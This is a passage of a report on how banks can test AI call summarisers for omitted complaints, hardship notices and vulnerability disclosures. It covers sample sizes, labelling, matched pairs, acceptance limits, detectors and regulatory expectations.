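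*CARE* reports more encouraging results. Its software uses GPT-5 Mini to pick out source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. In doctor–patient conversations, it highlighted 88.7% of the sentences that a larger model had labelled as omissions, but it had to highlight 29.3% of the conversation to do so, or about 15 sentences out of 52. Roughly a third of those 15 would be real omissions. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 60.3% of omissions with the software's help, compared with 50.4% without it, and took no longer. The software is better suited to helping a reviewer who can spend time on each note than to deciding which few notes deserve attention.

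Larger models may not by themselves close the gap between catching wrong answers and noticing missing ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, reviewing models caught wrongly inserted answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. As models in one family increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.77 at judging given answers and from 0.26 to 0.48 at listing all the answers. These models are small by current standards, so the pattern might not hold for the best ones.

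### What this suggests for customer calls

None of these studies tested summaries of customer calls, so applying their results to a bank is an inference. The bank's task should be easier in one way, because a medical checker has to work out which of about 38 facts matter in each consultation, whereas a bank can decide in advance that it cares about complaints, hardship notices, disputes and vulnerability disclosures. It could ask a model to quote every such remark in the transcript and then to check whether the summary records each one. This would avoid most of the grading, which accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost. Airbnb's judge, which had a specific question about the customer's issue, caught more than half of the incomplete summaries, but there were too few of them to prove that a specific question makes omissions easier to detect.

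Even with a fixed list, the model still has to recognise the remark. It must identify "They let me go on Friday" as a possible hardship notice before it can look for it in the summary. Suppose a checker recognises 80% of hardship notices in transcripts and, for those, notices 90% of the omissions. It would catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the omitted notices if its success at each step didn't depend on which notices the summary left out. It probably does depend on that, because a summariser is most likely to drop indirect remarks, and a checker built on a similar model may well overlook the same ones. The real figure could therefore be much lower than a test on plainly worded remarks would suggest.

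Detection would also be weak when a summary keeps only part of a complaint. Suppose the credit-card customer's summary said only "customer was unhappy about a fee". The closest comparison is the medical notes in which a fragment survived, where the evolved prompt caught 27.9% of the omissions and the pipeline caught 16.7%. This example differs slightly from the case in which both methods failed, because the summary doesn't restate the whole complaint anywhere.

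Telling the checker to be stricter may not be enough. One of the prompts that GEPA wrote for checking individual facts included the warning "a surviving fragment is not enough", and it did no better than the original on new consultations. Splitting the complaint into separate questions might work better. Does the summary record that she was dissatisfied? Does it give the cause? Does it mention the fee she was charged and the time she lost? The note about an unhappy customer would pass the first question and fail the last, and the checker could then flag the hours on hold as missing.

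## How can an organisation test its own summariser?

An organisation can test its summariser by having trained people mark the legally significant remarks in a set of conversations, and then counting how many of those remarks the summaries keep. The hard part is finding enough test calls, because such remarks are rare. For a bank, the work might go in this order:

1. List the types of remark that summaries must keep.
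2. Write rules for labelling each type, with borderline examples.
3. Collect calls that contain such remarks, and ordinary calls that don't.
4. Have two trained people label each full conversation separately, without seeing the summary.
5. Record where the two disagree.
6. Summarise the same calls with the system, prompt and settings that the bank uses in production.
7. Mark each remark as kept, weakened or missing, and report critical recall for each type.

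The bank should also decide what result it will accept before anyone sees the scores.

### Labelling the conversations

The labelling rules need examples, because legal definitions alone will leave labellers guessing about indirect remarks. An Australian lender might include these invented examples.

| Customer's words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty dollars is a bit steep. Anyway, about my new card." | Arguable complaint | She is dissatisfied but may not expect a response |
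| "I've just lost my job." | Arguable hardship notice | She hasn't said that she can't pay |
| "Money's tight, but I'll manage the payments." | Not a hardship notice | She expects to pay, though an agent should ask more |
| "What's this $60 to a garage?" | Not a dispute | She is asking for information |
| "What's this $60 to a garage? I don't own a car." | Dispute | She gives a reason to think the payment isn't hers |
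| "My husband always dealt with the bank." | Arguable vulnerability disclosure | She may be bereaved, separated or new to managing money |

The bank shouldn't force a yes-or-no label onto arguable remarks. Suppose the labellers agree that 80 remarks are hardship notices, and the summaries keep 76 of them (95%). The labellers disagree about another 40, and the summaries keep 24 of those (60%). Recall over all 120 is 83%. If the bank reported only on the 80 agreed notices, it would leave out the remarks that the summariser handles worst.

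In their medical benchmark, Fox and colleagues used the lower grade whenever two models disagreed about a fact's importance, which happened for 93 of 613 facts. That is cautious for a benchmark, but a bank that did the same would leave borderline remarks out of its measure of critical recall. An independent clinician who applied the same written rules to 12 errors gave similar grades, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

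Labellers shouldn't see the summary, because people tend to accept an answer already in front of them. A physician on the Fox team who checked 24 decisions with the answer on display agreed with all of them, but when the same physician graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, only 14 matched. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing the answer, but the team treats only the blind results as measurements.

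Labellers should also listen to the recording. If they work from the transcript alone, a remark that the speech recogniser garbled will be missing from both the labels and the summary, and the score will be too high.

Some of the calls will contain a real complaint or hardship notice that nobody has answered. The labellers need a way to pass these on at once, since the firm still owes those customers a response.

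### How many calls are enough?

If 2% of calls contain a hardship notice, 1,000 random calls will contain about 20, though chance could easily make it 12 or 29. Suppose the summaries keep all 20. Critical recall is then 100%, but the summariser may just have been lucky. One that omits a share *p* of notices will keep 20 in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)²⁰

A summariser with an omission rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 20 notices. A perfect score therefore rules out only omission rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

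To bring that limit below 1%, the bank needs at least 299 notices, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. A random sample of about 15,000 calls would contain that many on average but would fall short almost half the time, so a bank that wanted to be fairly sure of getting 299 would plan for about 16,500.

| Hardship notices in the test | Random calls needed, on average | Highest plausible omission rate if none are missed | Highest plausible omission rate if one is missed |
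|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 14,950 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 473 | 23,650 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

These numbers apply to each type of remark separately. A bank can't reach 299 by adding 250 complaints to 49 hardship notices, because the summariser may keep complaints far more reliably.

Requiring a perfect score on 299 notices would also fail some good summarisers. A summariser with a true omission rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail about a quarter of the time. With a larger test of 628 notices, the bank could allow two misses and still have 95% confidence that the omission rate is below 1%. The same summariser would then pass about 97% of the time.

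The calculations assume that each call is a separate piece of evidence. Ten versions of one conversation, or five calls from one customer about the same lost job, give the bank less evidence than the same number of unrelated calls. Fox and colleagues had several test notes from each consultation, so they calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole consultations.

### Finding real calls

Two labellers listening to 15,000 six-minute calls would need 3,000 hours between them. Most banks will want to search for calls likely to contain complaints or signs of hardship instead. The FCA's examples of good practice include an AI tool that reviews call recordings for signs of vulnerability, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. A similar tool could help build a test set, but the tool must search recordings or transcripts, not the summaries.

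Searching biases the test towards remarks that are easy to find, and the summariser probably keeps more of those. For example, a month might have 800 plain hardship notices and 200 indirect ones. If the summaries keep 98% of the plain notices and 70% of the indirect ones, true recall is 92.4%. If the search finds 90% of the plain notices but only 30% of the indirect ones, recall on the calls it finds is 95.8%, and the bank reports an omission rate of 4.2% when the real one is 7.6%.

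A search tool can also return too many ordinary calls. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on data from Dialpad's contact-centre business. Nine were decision models, which pick from a fixed set of answers and give each a probability. When a customer's request matched none of the listed purposes, eight of the nine correctly answered "no intent" only 6% to 27% of the time. The other, Gemini-Decision-1, did so 87% of the time. High confidence did not rule out this mistake. Of one model's 14 high-confidence errors, 12 involved assigning a purpose to a request that had none.

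A bank that asked such a model to choose between "complaint", "hardship notice" and "none" could therefore end up with thousands of routine calls. Labellers would waste time on those calls but would discard them. The calls that the search misses damage the test more because nobody looks at them.

The bank can find some of them by pulling the earlier calls of customers who later missed payments, entered a hardship arrangement or took a case to the ombudsman. The customer advocate in ASIC's review of home lenders did something similar with the files of borrowers on ordinary repayment arrangements. This approach doesn't depend on the customer's wording, but it misses people who struggled on without reappearing in the records.

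The bank should also label a random sample of the calls that its search rejected. Suppose the search picks out 3,000 calls from 100,000, and labellers check 1,000 of the remaining 97,000 without finding a hardship notice. Up to 0.3% of the rejected calls, or about 290, could still contain one. That limit is loose, but without it the bank might assume that the search found everything.

### Making matched pairs

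A matched pair is two versions of a conversation that differ by one remark. A tester could take a call about a new card, add "They let me go on Friday, so there won't be anything for you on the 14th", and run both versions through the summariser. The summary of the altered call should record the remark, and the summary of the original should not suggest any hardship. One pair can therefore reveal both an omission and a fabrication, without any dispute about what the conversation contained.

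Pairs can make a test too easy if the added remarks are too plain, or too hard if the remarks are less prominent than they would be in a real conversation. A real customer who has lost her job may mention it twice, and the agent will usually respond, whereas an inserted line appears once and may get no reply. Testers should rewrite the surrounding turns so that the conversation still makes sense.

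Removing a customer's remark from a real call may leave behind the agent's reply to it, such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Fox and colleagues had to discard 92 of 277 such edits to medical notes. A bank would be editing conversations instead, but it should expect to discard a similar share.

Fox and colleagues also included consultations written by people who didn't know what kinds of error would be planted for the benchmark. A bank could ask experienced agents to write typical calls without telling them what the test is for.

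Real calls give the better estimate of how often the summariser omits something. Pairs are better for finding out why, since the tester can change one feature at a time. A single score combining the two would be hard to interpret.

### What to vary

Testers should vary how directly the customer speaks (three levels), when the remark comes in the call (three positions), the customer's accent (four accents) and the amount of competing business in the call (two levels). This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations for each type of remark. With one call per combination, each level of directness appears in 24 calls and each accent in 18.

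A set of that size can reveal large differences. If the summaries keep all 24 plain hardship notices but only 12 of the 24 indirect ones, the bank has found a serious weakness. But the set can't establish that the summariser works equally well for everyone, since a summariser with a perfect score on 18 calls in one accent could still have an omission rate of about 15% for that accent.

Accents have to be tested with audio, because typing a remark into a transcript skips speech recognition. People who have the accent should read the scripts over an ordinary phone line. Dialect can also change what a phrase means. In Scotland, "I've been paid off" can mean "I've lost my job", but on a call about a loan, a summariser could take it to mean that the customer has cleared the debt.

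To check whether competing topics affect the summary, the tester can put the same hardship notice in two calls. One call covers only the notice. The other resembles the invented call, where the customer also has a late fee, an unfamiliar payment and a new card to discuss. A summariser that passes the test on the first call may still produce something like Summary C on the second.

Consultants and lawyers recommend parts of this. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* (2025) advises financial firms to test whether results are fair across customer groups, and to simulate customers, including vulnerable ones. Wahid, in *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes*, suggests evaluating systems with vulnerable people before deployment. Involving them would also help with a bank's scripts, because someone who has been through debt or illness may know better than a compliance team how people talk about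 it.

### Running the summariser and marking the results

The test has to use everything that affects a real summary, including the speech recogniser, template, length limit and any filter. A model tested on clean transcripts with a general prompt may do much better than the product that contains it. If agents edit the drafts, the bank should score the saved note as well as the draft, because only the saved note reaches later readers.

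A model can write different summaries of the same call, so it is worth summarising each call several times. A remark that appears in two out of three summaries counts as two-thirds of a remark kept. Scoring only the best summary would overstate the system's performance, since in practice each customer's call is summarised only once. The bank should separately count the calls that produced no summary.

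Reviewers have to decide whether a colleague could act on each summary, and should count a vague mention of a customer's remark as weakened, not kept. People can do this for a few hundred remarks.

Using a cheaper model as the marker is risky. Laskar and colleagues had 22 models rate AI-written summaries and lists of follow-up tasks on faithfulness, completeness and how well they followed instructions, then compared the ratings with those of two stronger models. The highest rank correlation with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was 0.66, where 1 means the same order, and several small models were close to zero. Even a high correlation would only have shown agreement with a stronger model, which could miss the same omissions.

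### Setting an acceptance limit

A firm owes its duties to each customer individually, so no omission rate is safe merely because it is low. A limit is still useful for deciding whether to put a system into service. The bank can start by turning the rate into people:

customers affected = calls × share with the remark × omission rate × share that no other record catches

Suppose an organisation takes a million calls a year, 2% of them include a hardship notice, the summariser omits 1% of those notices, and other records catch half of the omissions. Then 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 100 customers a year would have their hardship notices go unanswered. Managers may find it easier to judge whether 100 unanswered hardship notices are tolerable than whether 99% recall is good.

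The harm each type of error causes also matters, and omissions usually do more harm than false records. An agent may spend ten minutes on an unnecessary call if a summary wrongly records a hardship notice, but a customer whose real notice is omitted may face fees, collections and a damaged credit record.

Suppose an organisation tests two prompts on a year's calls. With the first, the summariser omits 200 hardship notices and records 500 that customers never gave. With the second, it omits 100 and falsely records 5,000. The second prompt prevents 100 omissions but adds 4,500 false records, or 45 for each omission prevented. It is better if an omission costs more than 45 times as much as a false record. If an omission costs £2,000 and a false record costs £20, switching to the second prompt would save £110,000.

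These sums are invented, and a real bank would struggle to put a price on a lost home. The calculation also leaves out the effect of false records on staff, who may stop believing even the accurate notes after a few hundred calls to customers about problems they don't have. A separate cap on false records would guard against this.

Limits can differ by type of remark. A customer whose complaint is left out of a summary may complain again, but someone who found it hard to mention an illness may not repeat it. The bank should compare each limit with the highest plausible omission rate, not the observed rate. If a summariser keeps all 100 hardship notices in a test, the bank still can't conclude that it meets a 1% limit, because its true omission rate could be 3%.

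### Can a checker monitor every summary?

A bank might prefer to have software check every summary after launch, using the pipeline or the evolved prompt that Fox and colleagues tested. How useful either would be depends heavily on how rare omissions are.

Suppose 100 summaries out of 100,000 omit a legally significant remark. The pipeline, with a detection rate of 24.6%, would find about 25 of them. Its false-alarm rate of 2.7%, applied to the 99,900 sound summaries, would produce about 2,700 false alarms. The evolved prompt would find about 37 omissions and raise about 6,200 false alarms. These rates come from medical notes.

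| Checker | Notes on which Fox and colleagues measured it | Omissions found | False alarms | Flags to review per omission found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 25 | 2,700 | 111 |
| Evolved prompt | Benchmark | 37 | 6,200 | 169 |
| Pipeline | Commercial scribes | 52 | 22,400 | 434 |
| Evolved prompt | Commercial scribes | 85 | 44,200 | 520 |

The rates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the pipeline's false-alarm rate on the benchmark runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so the 2,700 false alarms could be about 900 to 7,600. For the evolved prompt, the range is about 3,100 to 12,300 false alarms.

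If reviewing a flag takes ten minutes and costs £5, staff time comes to about £550 for each omission the pipeline finds and about £840 for each one the evolved prompt finds. The evolved prompt finds 12 more omissions but raises about 3,500 more flags, so each extra omission costs around £1,400 to find. On this basis, the pipeline is the better choice for a bank that puts the harm of an omission at £1,000, and the evolved prompt is better for one that puts it at £2,000. Running the software costs extra. At the prices Fox and colleagues paid, processing 100,000 notes would cost about $45,000 with the pipeline and $14,000 with three runs of the evolved prompt.

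Narrowing the search first helps much more than switching checkers. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 calls contain a legally significant remark, and the bank could pick out exactly those, the pipeline would still find 25 omissions but raise only about 50 false alarms, so about one flag in three would be right. In practice, the search would miss some of those 2,000 calls.

A checker's flags are also a poor way to estimate the omission rate. In the example, the pipeline flags 2.7% of summaries, 27 times the true rate of 0.1%. Subtracting the expected false alarms would correct the estimate only if the bank knew the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The bank still needs labelled calls to measure the omission rate.

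### Did the right process start on time?

Good critical recall does little for customers if nobody acts on the notes. In an end-to-end test, the bank traces each labelled call into its other systems and checks whether the complaint, hardship or dispute process started before its deadline. The bank can do this with past calls, or have testers phone the live service with scripted problems on test accounts.

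Invented results for 300 hardship notices might look like this.

| | Process started on time | Process didn't start on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the notice | 270 | 15 | 285 |
| Summary omitted the notice | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

Critical recall is 95%, but only 92% of the customers got a response on time. More than half of the failures happened even though the summary was good, so a better prompt wouldn't fix them. In six cases, an agent evidently recorded the hardship somewhere else or transferred the caller. An organisation that measured only summaries would miss both the failures that followed good summaries and the agents' actions in these six cases.

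The FCA's reviews of how firms apply the Consumer Duty support this kind of test. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026) reports that some firms had evidence of testing and new tools but couldn't show the outcomes for vulnerable customers. Forvis Mazars' *Consumer Duty* describes a small firm that the FCA praised for checking the customer's outcome as well as whether it had delivered the service correctly. The same review criticised firms for relying too heavily on complaints data. That criticism is especially relevant here because omissions can distort complaints data too.

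Handovers between digital and human channels deserve particular attention, and Wahid recommends testing them. A customer who tells a chatbot that she can't pay and then speaks to an agent depends on the summary the agent receives.

### Comparing the summariser with agents' own notes

A summariser that omits 7% of hardship notices may still be an improvement on agents' own notes. To find out, the bank needs agents' notes on comparable calls. Old notes are easy to get, but products, training and staff may have changed since. Turning the summariser off for a random selection of calls gives a fairer comparison. It is better not to tell agents that anyone will score those notes, because they would probably write more carefully.

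The bank can also compare both kinds of note on the same calls by having agents write their own before they see the draft. Suppose it does this for 200 hardship notices.

| | Agent's note kept it | Agent's note omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary kept it | 150 | 36 |
| AI summary omitted it | 8 | 6 |

The AI summaries keep 93% of the notices and the agents' notes keep 79%. Replacing the notes with the summaries would keep 36 notices that the bank now misses but lose eight that it now catches. Those eight calls are worth reading individually because they may have something in common, such as a phrase that local staff understand but the AI summaries leave out.

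The people marking the notes shouldn't know who or what wrote each one. If a model chooses between notes, the bank should show it each pair in both orders. In the Dialpad tests, one decision model picked the first answer it saw in both orders for 45.6% of pairs, so its choice often depended on position rather than content.

### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt, template or speech recogniser can change what summaries omit, so each needs a new test. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing the product's name, so it is worth asking for notice of updates in the contract and still running a small set of matched pairs every week.

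The old and new versions should summarise the same calls. Only remarks that one version keeps and the other omits help show which is better. If the new version keeps 12 remarks that the old one omits, and omits four that the old one keeps, it looks better, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bank might want to test more calls before it decides.

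The more prompts a team tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. A summariser that omits 1% of hardship notices has about a 5% chance of omitting none in a test of 299. If a team tries 14 prompts of that quality, each on fresh calls, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The winning prompt should therefore be tested on a final set of calls that nobody has used before. Reusing one set for years is also unreliable, because staff will gradually adjust the prompt to suit it.

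### What regulators expect and what firms do

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published guidance in *AI in financial services* (2026), with examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and work with firms. The guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA has long said that it won't write rules specifically for AI, but Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready of how they meet the regulator's expectations. For a summariser, the natural evidence would be a record of test calls, disagreements, limits and results.

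An FCA review of 27 July 2026 examined how firms check whether customers get good outcomes. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that small firms can use a short list of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm. A small lender could reasonably begin with hardship notices and a few dozen matched pairs, as long as it doesn't present a perfect score as proof of a low omission rate. Professional Adviser's *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks* (2026) reports that the FCA also found some firms' monitoring wasn't clearly focused on outcomes or the risk of harm. A dashboard of average faithfulness scores could be criticised for the same reason.

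Some banks are testing AI with the regulator's help. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* names NatWest, Monzo and Santander in the first group and lists more efficient complaint handling among the uses on trial. The FCA has committed to publishing an evaluation after about 12 months, which could show how banks test such tools in practice.

Survey evidence suggests that many firms do little testing of this kind. ArvatoConnect, an outsourcing company that sells customer services, surveyed 1,000 senior decision-makers at British banks, insurers and other financial firms, and Financial Reporter published the results in *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*. Although 82% of the firms had already introduced AI tools meant to support vulnerable customers, only 27% tested AI systems with scenarios involving such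 customers, and 31% tested for biased or unethical results before deployment. About a third of the leaders were unsure how to test AI against scenarios involving vulnerable customers. The questions covered AI in general, so the share of firms that check what their summaries leave out could be even smaller.

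## What limits the harm when a summary is incomplete?

Testing gives a bank a rough idea of how often its summariser omits a hardship notice, but it doesn't protect the customers whose notices are omitted. To protect them, the bank needs another way to catch the notice, or a way to spot the omission before it causes harm. Banks and regulators have described several such safeguards in use, but no published trial appears to have measured how much harm any of them prevents on customer calls.

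### Required fields

The easiest safeguard to add is a template change that requires an entry under each of four headings (complaint, hardship, dispute and support needs), giving either what the customer said or "none found". The headings make the model check for each type of remark, so it may include some that it would otherwise have omitted. If it still missed all four, Summary A would end with four false entries, but an entry such as "Hardship: none found" would give the agent who took the call a specific claim to challenge. Microsoft's option to hide empty headings has the opposite effect, so a bank that adopts these fields should leave it off.

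The nearest thing to evidence is an example in the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026). A small firm found that its client notes were inconsistent and introduced meeting-recording software with a template that included sections for vulnerability. The firm said this made vulnerabilities easier to see, but the example includes no figures. The FCA also warns that a new tool or checklist doesn't by itself show that customers are better off. It suggests that firms define the improvement they want and then check sample files for it.

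A mistaken "none found" could do more harm than not mentioning hardship at all. Someone who reads Summary A might still wonder whether the customer can pay, but "Hardship: none found" gives the reader a wrong answer. A bank can reduce this risk by having people listen to a random sample of calls whose summaries contain that entry.

Models can also choose an answer when the correct response is "none". Most decision models in the tests by Laskar and colleagues rarely answered "no intent". When none of three help articles answered a customer's question, three of the leading decision models chose "none" in only 26% to 49% of cases, while two general-purpose language models did so about three-quarters of the time. A summariser with the same tendency would put something under every heading, and staff would soon stop reading the entries.

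### A detector that reads the transcript

Separate software can search the transcript directly for these remarks, so an omission from the summary doesn't affect it. Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, one of the ten lenders in ASIC's hardship review, has built such a detector. According to iTnews' *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank is finding hardship in customer calls with AI*, it flags signs of hardship a couple of minutes after the software picks them up. A team leader then listens to the call, coaches the agent and fixes the problem for the customer. The bank began with keywords and moved to generative AI, which it says recognises hardship much better than keywords and better than some of its staff, though it hasn't published figures.

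The FCA describes similar tools as good practice. Its 2025 review of how banks and building societies handle bereavement and powers of attorney found that some firms used AI, including speech analytics, to highlight remarks that could indicate vulnerability, either during the call or in an automatic review afterwards. This helped firms support customers whose vulnerability staff had missed at the time. The FCA's approval is a reason to consider a detector, but the FCA doesn't report how many remarks the tools found or missed, so its approval isn't evidence that any particular one works.

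Keyword lists are the simplest detectors. Asthana and Lovegrove, in *Vulnerable customers*, give "lost my job", "worried" and "ill" as example search terms. That list would catch the credit-card customer if she said "I lost my job", but not if she said "They let me go on Friday". It would also flag a customer who said he was worried that a parcel might arrive while he was out.

Language models should handle indirect wording better. The Dialpad study by Laskar and colleagues gives some idea of how well they answer questions about real calls. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had verified the caller's identity, the best models were right about 88% of the time. When models had to choose one of 30 labels for the outcome of a call, the best reached only 55%. These figures exaggerate the difference in performance, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. But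 separate yes-or-no questions also suit the task better than a single label, because one call can contain a complaint, a hardship notice and a dispute.

Decision models are cheap enough to run on every call. The three that Laskar and colleagues used through online services cost $0.09 to $0.23 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, asking four questions about each of a million calls would cost roughly $360 to $920, assuming one request per question and transcripts of similar length. By contrast, manual review often covers fewer than 2% of calls, according to IT Brief Australia. In ASIC's 2024 review, most lenders that checked quality aimed for two to six assessments per employee per month.

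A bank can't use these results to estimate how many hardship notices a detector would miss, because none of the tasks tested whether models could find complaints, hardship or vulnerability. High accuracy would also mean little for rare remarks, since a detector that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. On the yes-or-no tasks, three decision models were right 91% to 96% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 0.9. Laskar and colleagues suggest accepting such answers and sending the rest to a stronger model. For hardship, a bank should be warier of a confident "no" than of a confident "yes", because nobody would follow up the "no".

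The lender Finance One has run software on more than 300,000 calls and reports that adherence to its hardship processes improved by 42%. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether customers got help.

### Too many flags and shared blind spots

Because legally significant remarks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than staff can check. Making each flag quick to check helps. Aveni's *8 ways we've embedded the FCA's guidance*, a supplier's account of its own product, describes flags that point to the exact part of the call. If a bank had 2,700 false alarms, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 450 hours. Listening to only the minute around each flagged remark would take 45 hours. The bank can also put the most urgent flags first, such as a hardship notice from someone whose payment is due this week.

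The detector may miss the same remarks as the summariser. Suppose customers give 1,000 hardship notices, the summariser omits 50, and the detector misses 20% of notices overall. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, both would miss about 10 notices. But if the 50 omitted notices were mostly indirect and the detector missed 60% of the 50, both would miss 30. Using a different supplier's model might reduce the overlap, though a bank would have to test this on its own calls.

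Changing the model doesn't help if the speech recogniser garbles "let me go", because the summariser and the detector both work from the same transcript. ASIC tried voice analytics on life-insurance sales calls in 2019 and saw "great potential", but iTnews' *ASIC plan for AI snoops on insurance calls strains hearing* reports that insurers first needed to record calls at higher quality. Slides from the trial (ASIC, 2019) also list separate channels for the speakers and the quality of the transcription engine among the things that affect accuracy. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a bank can still record the customer and agent separately, and run a second recogniser on a sample of calls to see which remarks the first one lost.

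### From detection to help

A flag or completed field protects the customer only if someone acts on it. In its review of banks and building societies, the FCA found staff who failed to check or respond to support needs already recorded on a customer's profile. Some cases stalled because they had been "lost" in the firm's systems. An entry under "hardship" should therefore open a hardship case automatically, so the response doesn't depend on the next colleague reading the note.

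Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, describes a disclosure that reached the right people. The charity Money and Mental Health, where Stevens works, sent a mystery shopper to a bank's in-app chat. The shopper told the chatbot that they were struggling with their mental health and it was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot detected this and passed the conversation to a member of staff, who acknowledged the disclosure and asked open questions. When the shopper said they weren't comfortable using the phone, the adviser transferred the chat directly to a specialist team, and the shopper didn't have to tell the story again.

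The credit-card customer needed much the same treatment, because she also finds phone calls hard. But this was one test, at a bank the charity had worked with for years, and the shopper disclosed the problem directly and in writing. A passing remark during a call about a new card would be harder to catch.

The FCA's monitoring review describes a similar chat service, whose average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes in six months. The chatbot recognises keywords that may indicate vulnerability and sends those cases to the right team. The published figures cover response speed but not how many disclosures the chatbot misses. Stevens also points out that "AI" here probably means keyword recognition or routing of a kind contact centres have used for over a decade.

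Software that analyses calls also can't find failures elsewhere in the process. iTnews' *NAB runs loan deferral calls through speech analytics* describes how NAB's hardship team used such software during the pandemic, including on more than 60,000 Covid check-in calls. Yet from 2018 to 2023, NAB failed to answer some hardship applications because staff were using the wrong button.

### Quotations and the recording

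For each legally significant remark, the note can include the customer's exact words and a link to that moment in the recording. This mainly protects against summaries that soften what the customer said. "I was on hold for two hours and you still charged me" gives a colleague a reason to open a complaint, which "Late fee discussed" does not. Simple software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript, and the link lets a colleague hear the tone. Quotations don't help if the summariser missed the remark entirely. The case for them rests on reasoning rather than evidence of results. Aveni's description shows that suppliers offer such links, but not that colleagues use them or make better decisions because of them.

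Keeping a call's recording preserves the evidence but doesn't prompt anyone to look for it. Its value depends on how long the firm keeps it and whether staff can find it. Westpac didn't identify the first of its system failures until more than six years after the first forms went missing, so a bank that deleted recordings after a year could have trouble working out what an old summary left out. Keeping only the calls that a detector flagged would save storage, but the bank would lose the recordings it needs to find out what the detector missed.

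### Asking the agent and the customer

The agent can confirm what the note contains before saving it. People are poor at spotting omissions, so a general question such as "Is this summary correct?" is unlikely to help much. A specific question such as "Did she say anything about trouble paying?" is better because it names what the agent needs to remember. Bendigo next plans to combine this kind of check with its detector. During the call, the agent will see a message that the customer may be in hardship and will answer yes or no. An agent who doesn't know what counts as hardship may still answer wrongly.

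If confirmation questions add 15 seconds to each of a million calls a year, they take about 4,200 hours, and agents with strict call-time targets will be tempted to click through. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) lists removing or adjusting these targets for staff who deal with vulnerable customers as an example of good practice. Asking only when the detector and the summary disagree would save time, though it wouldn't catch remarks that both had missed.

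Agents may also remember less of a call once software writes the notes. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own AI-drafted notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Contact-centre agents speak to far more people than clinicians do, so it makes sense to ask them about each call before the next one begins.

The customer is the only other person who knows what she said. The agent could read the main points back to her before hanging up, or the bank could send her a short message afterwards:

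> We've changed your address and ordered a new card. We haven't recorded a complaint, a payment you don't recognise or any difficulty making your next payment. If that's wrong, reply to this message.

This costs very little, and she could answer without phoning. It also gives her her own record if the recording disappears. But if she doesn't reply, the bank can't assume the note is complete. A customer who has just forced herself to mention panic attacks may not want to raise them again. In the FCA's consumer research, only four in ten people with characteristics of vulnerability had told any of their financial providers about their circumstances, and some of those had to do so repeatedly.

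A message can also put a customer at risk if someone else reads it. One borrower in ASIC's 2024 review had left her home because of family violence. The bank should leave out sensitive details and let customers choose where the message goes. No trial appears to have tested how many customers would read such a message and correct it.

### Working back from later trouble

Some omissions become visible only when something goes wrong, such as a missed payment, a second complaint or a case at the ombudsman. The bank can then compare the customer's earlier calls with the notes and look for a remark that nobody acted on. If it finds one, it can correct that case and then search for others with the same cause, such as a faulty template. The FCA's monitoring review includes a small firm that acts when vulnerability flags are missed, and another firm that reopens the case, corrects the outcome, updates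 the customer and coaches the staff member.

Some evidence from customer files supports this safeguard. The customer advocate who re-examined 20 files at an Australian lender found at least five missed hardship notices. Few lenders routinely re-examine files this way. Of the ten that ASIC reviewed, one said it did a quality assessment after a complaint, and two reviewed the whole file before starting mortgage enforcement.

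The reviewer has to look at the customer's whole history. In the family-violence case, the hardship team failed to act on the borrower's notice and told her to call back after a court hearing, and the lender reported a missed repayment to credit agencies. The account still passed its quality check, because the checklist mostly covered individual steps such as whether staff had identified the caller correctly.

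A bank that reviews past calls only after a complaint or default acts too late to prevent the first harm, and it misses customers who never complain or default. It would help to search a customer's recent calls for signs of hardship as soon as she misses a payment, before charging a fee or contacting her. Far fewer customers miss a payment than phone the bank, so staff might also have time to listen to the calls. This proposal is based on how the process works and needs a trial.

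### Health details and data protection

Safeguards that capture more about the customer also create more sensitive data. Health information is special category data under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), so to use it a firm needs a specific legal condition, such as explicit consent, as well as an ordinary lawful basis. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds a condition for protecting the economic well-being of people whose illness or disability makes them less able to protect it themselves, but this condition generally applies only where the firm can't reasonably get consent. A detector's label, such as "possible mental-health problem", may also count as health data, even if it is wrong.

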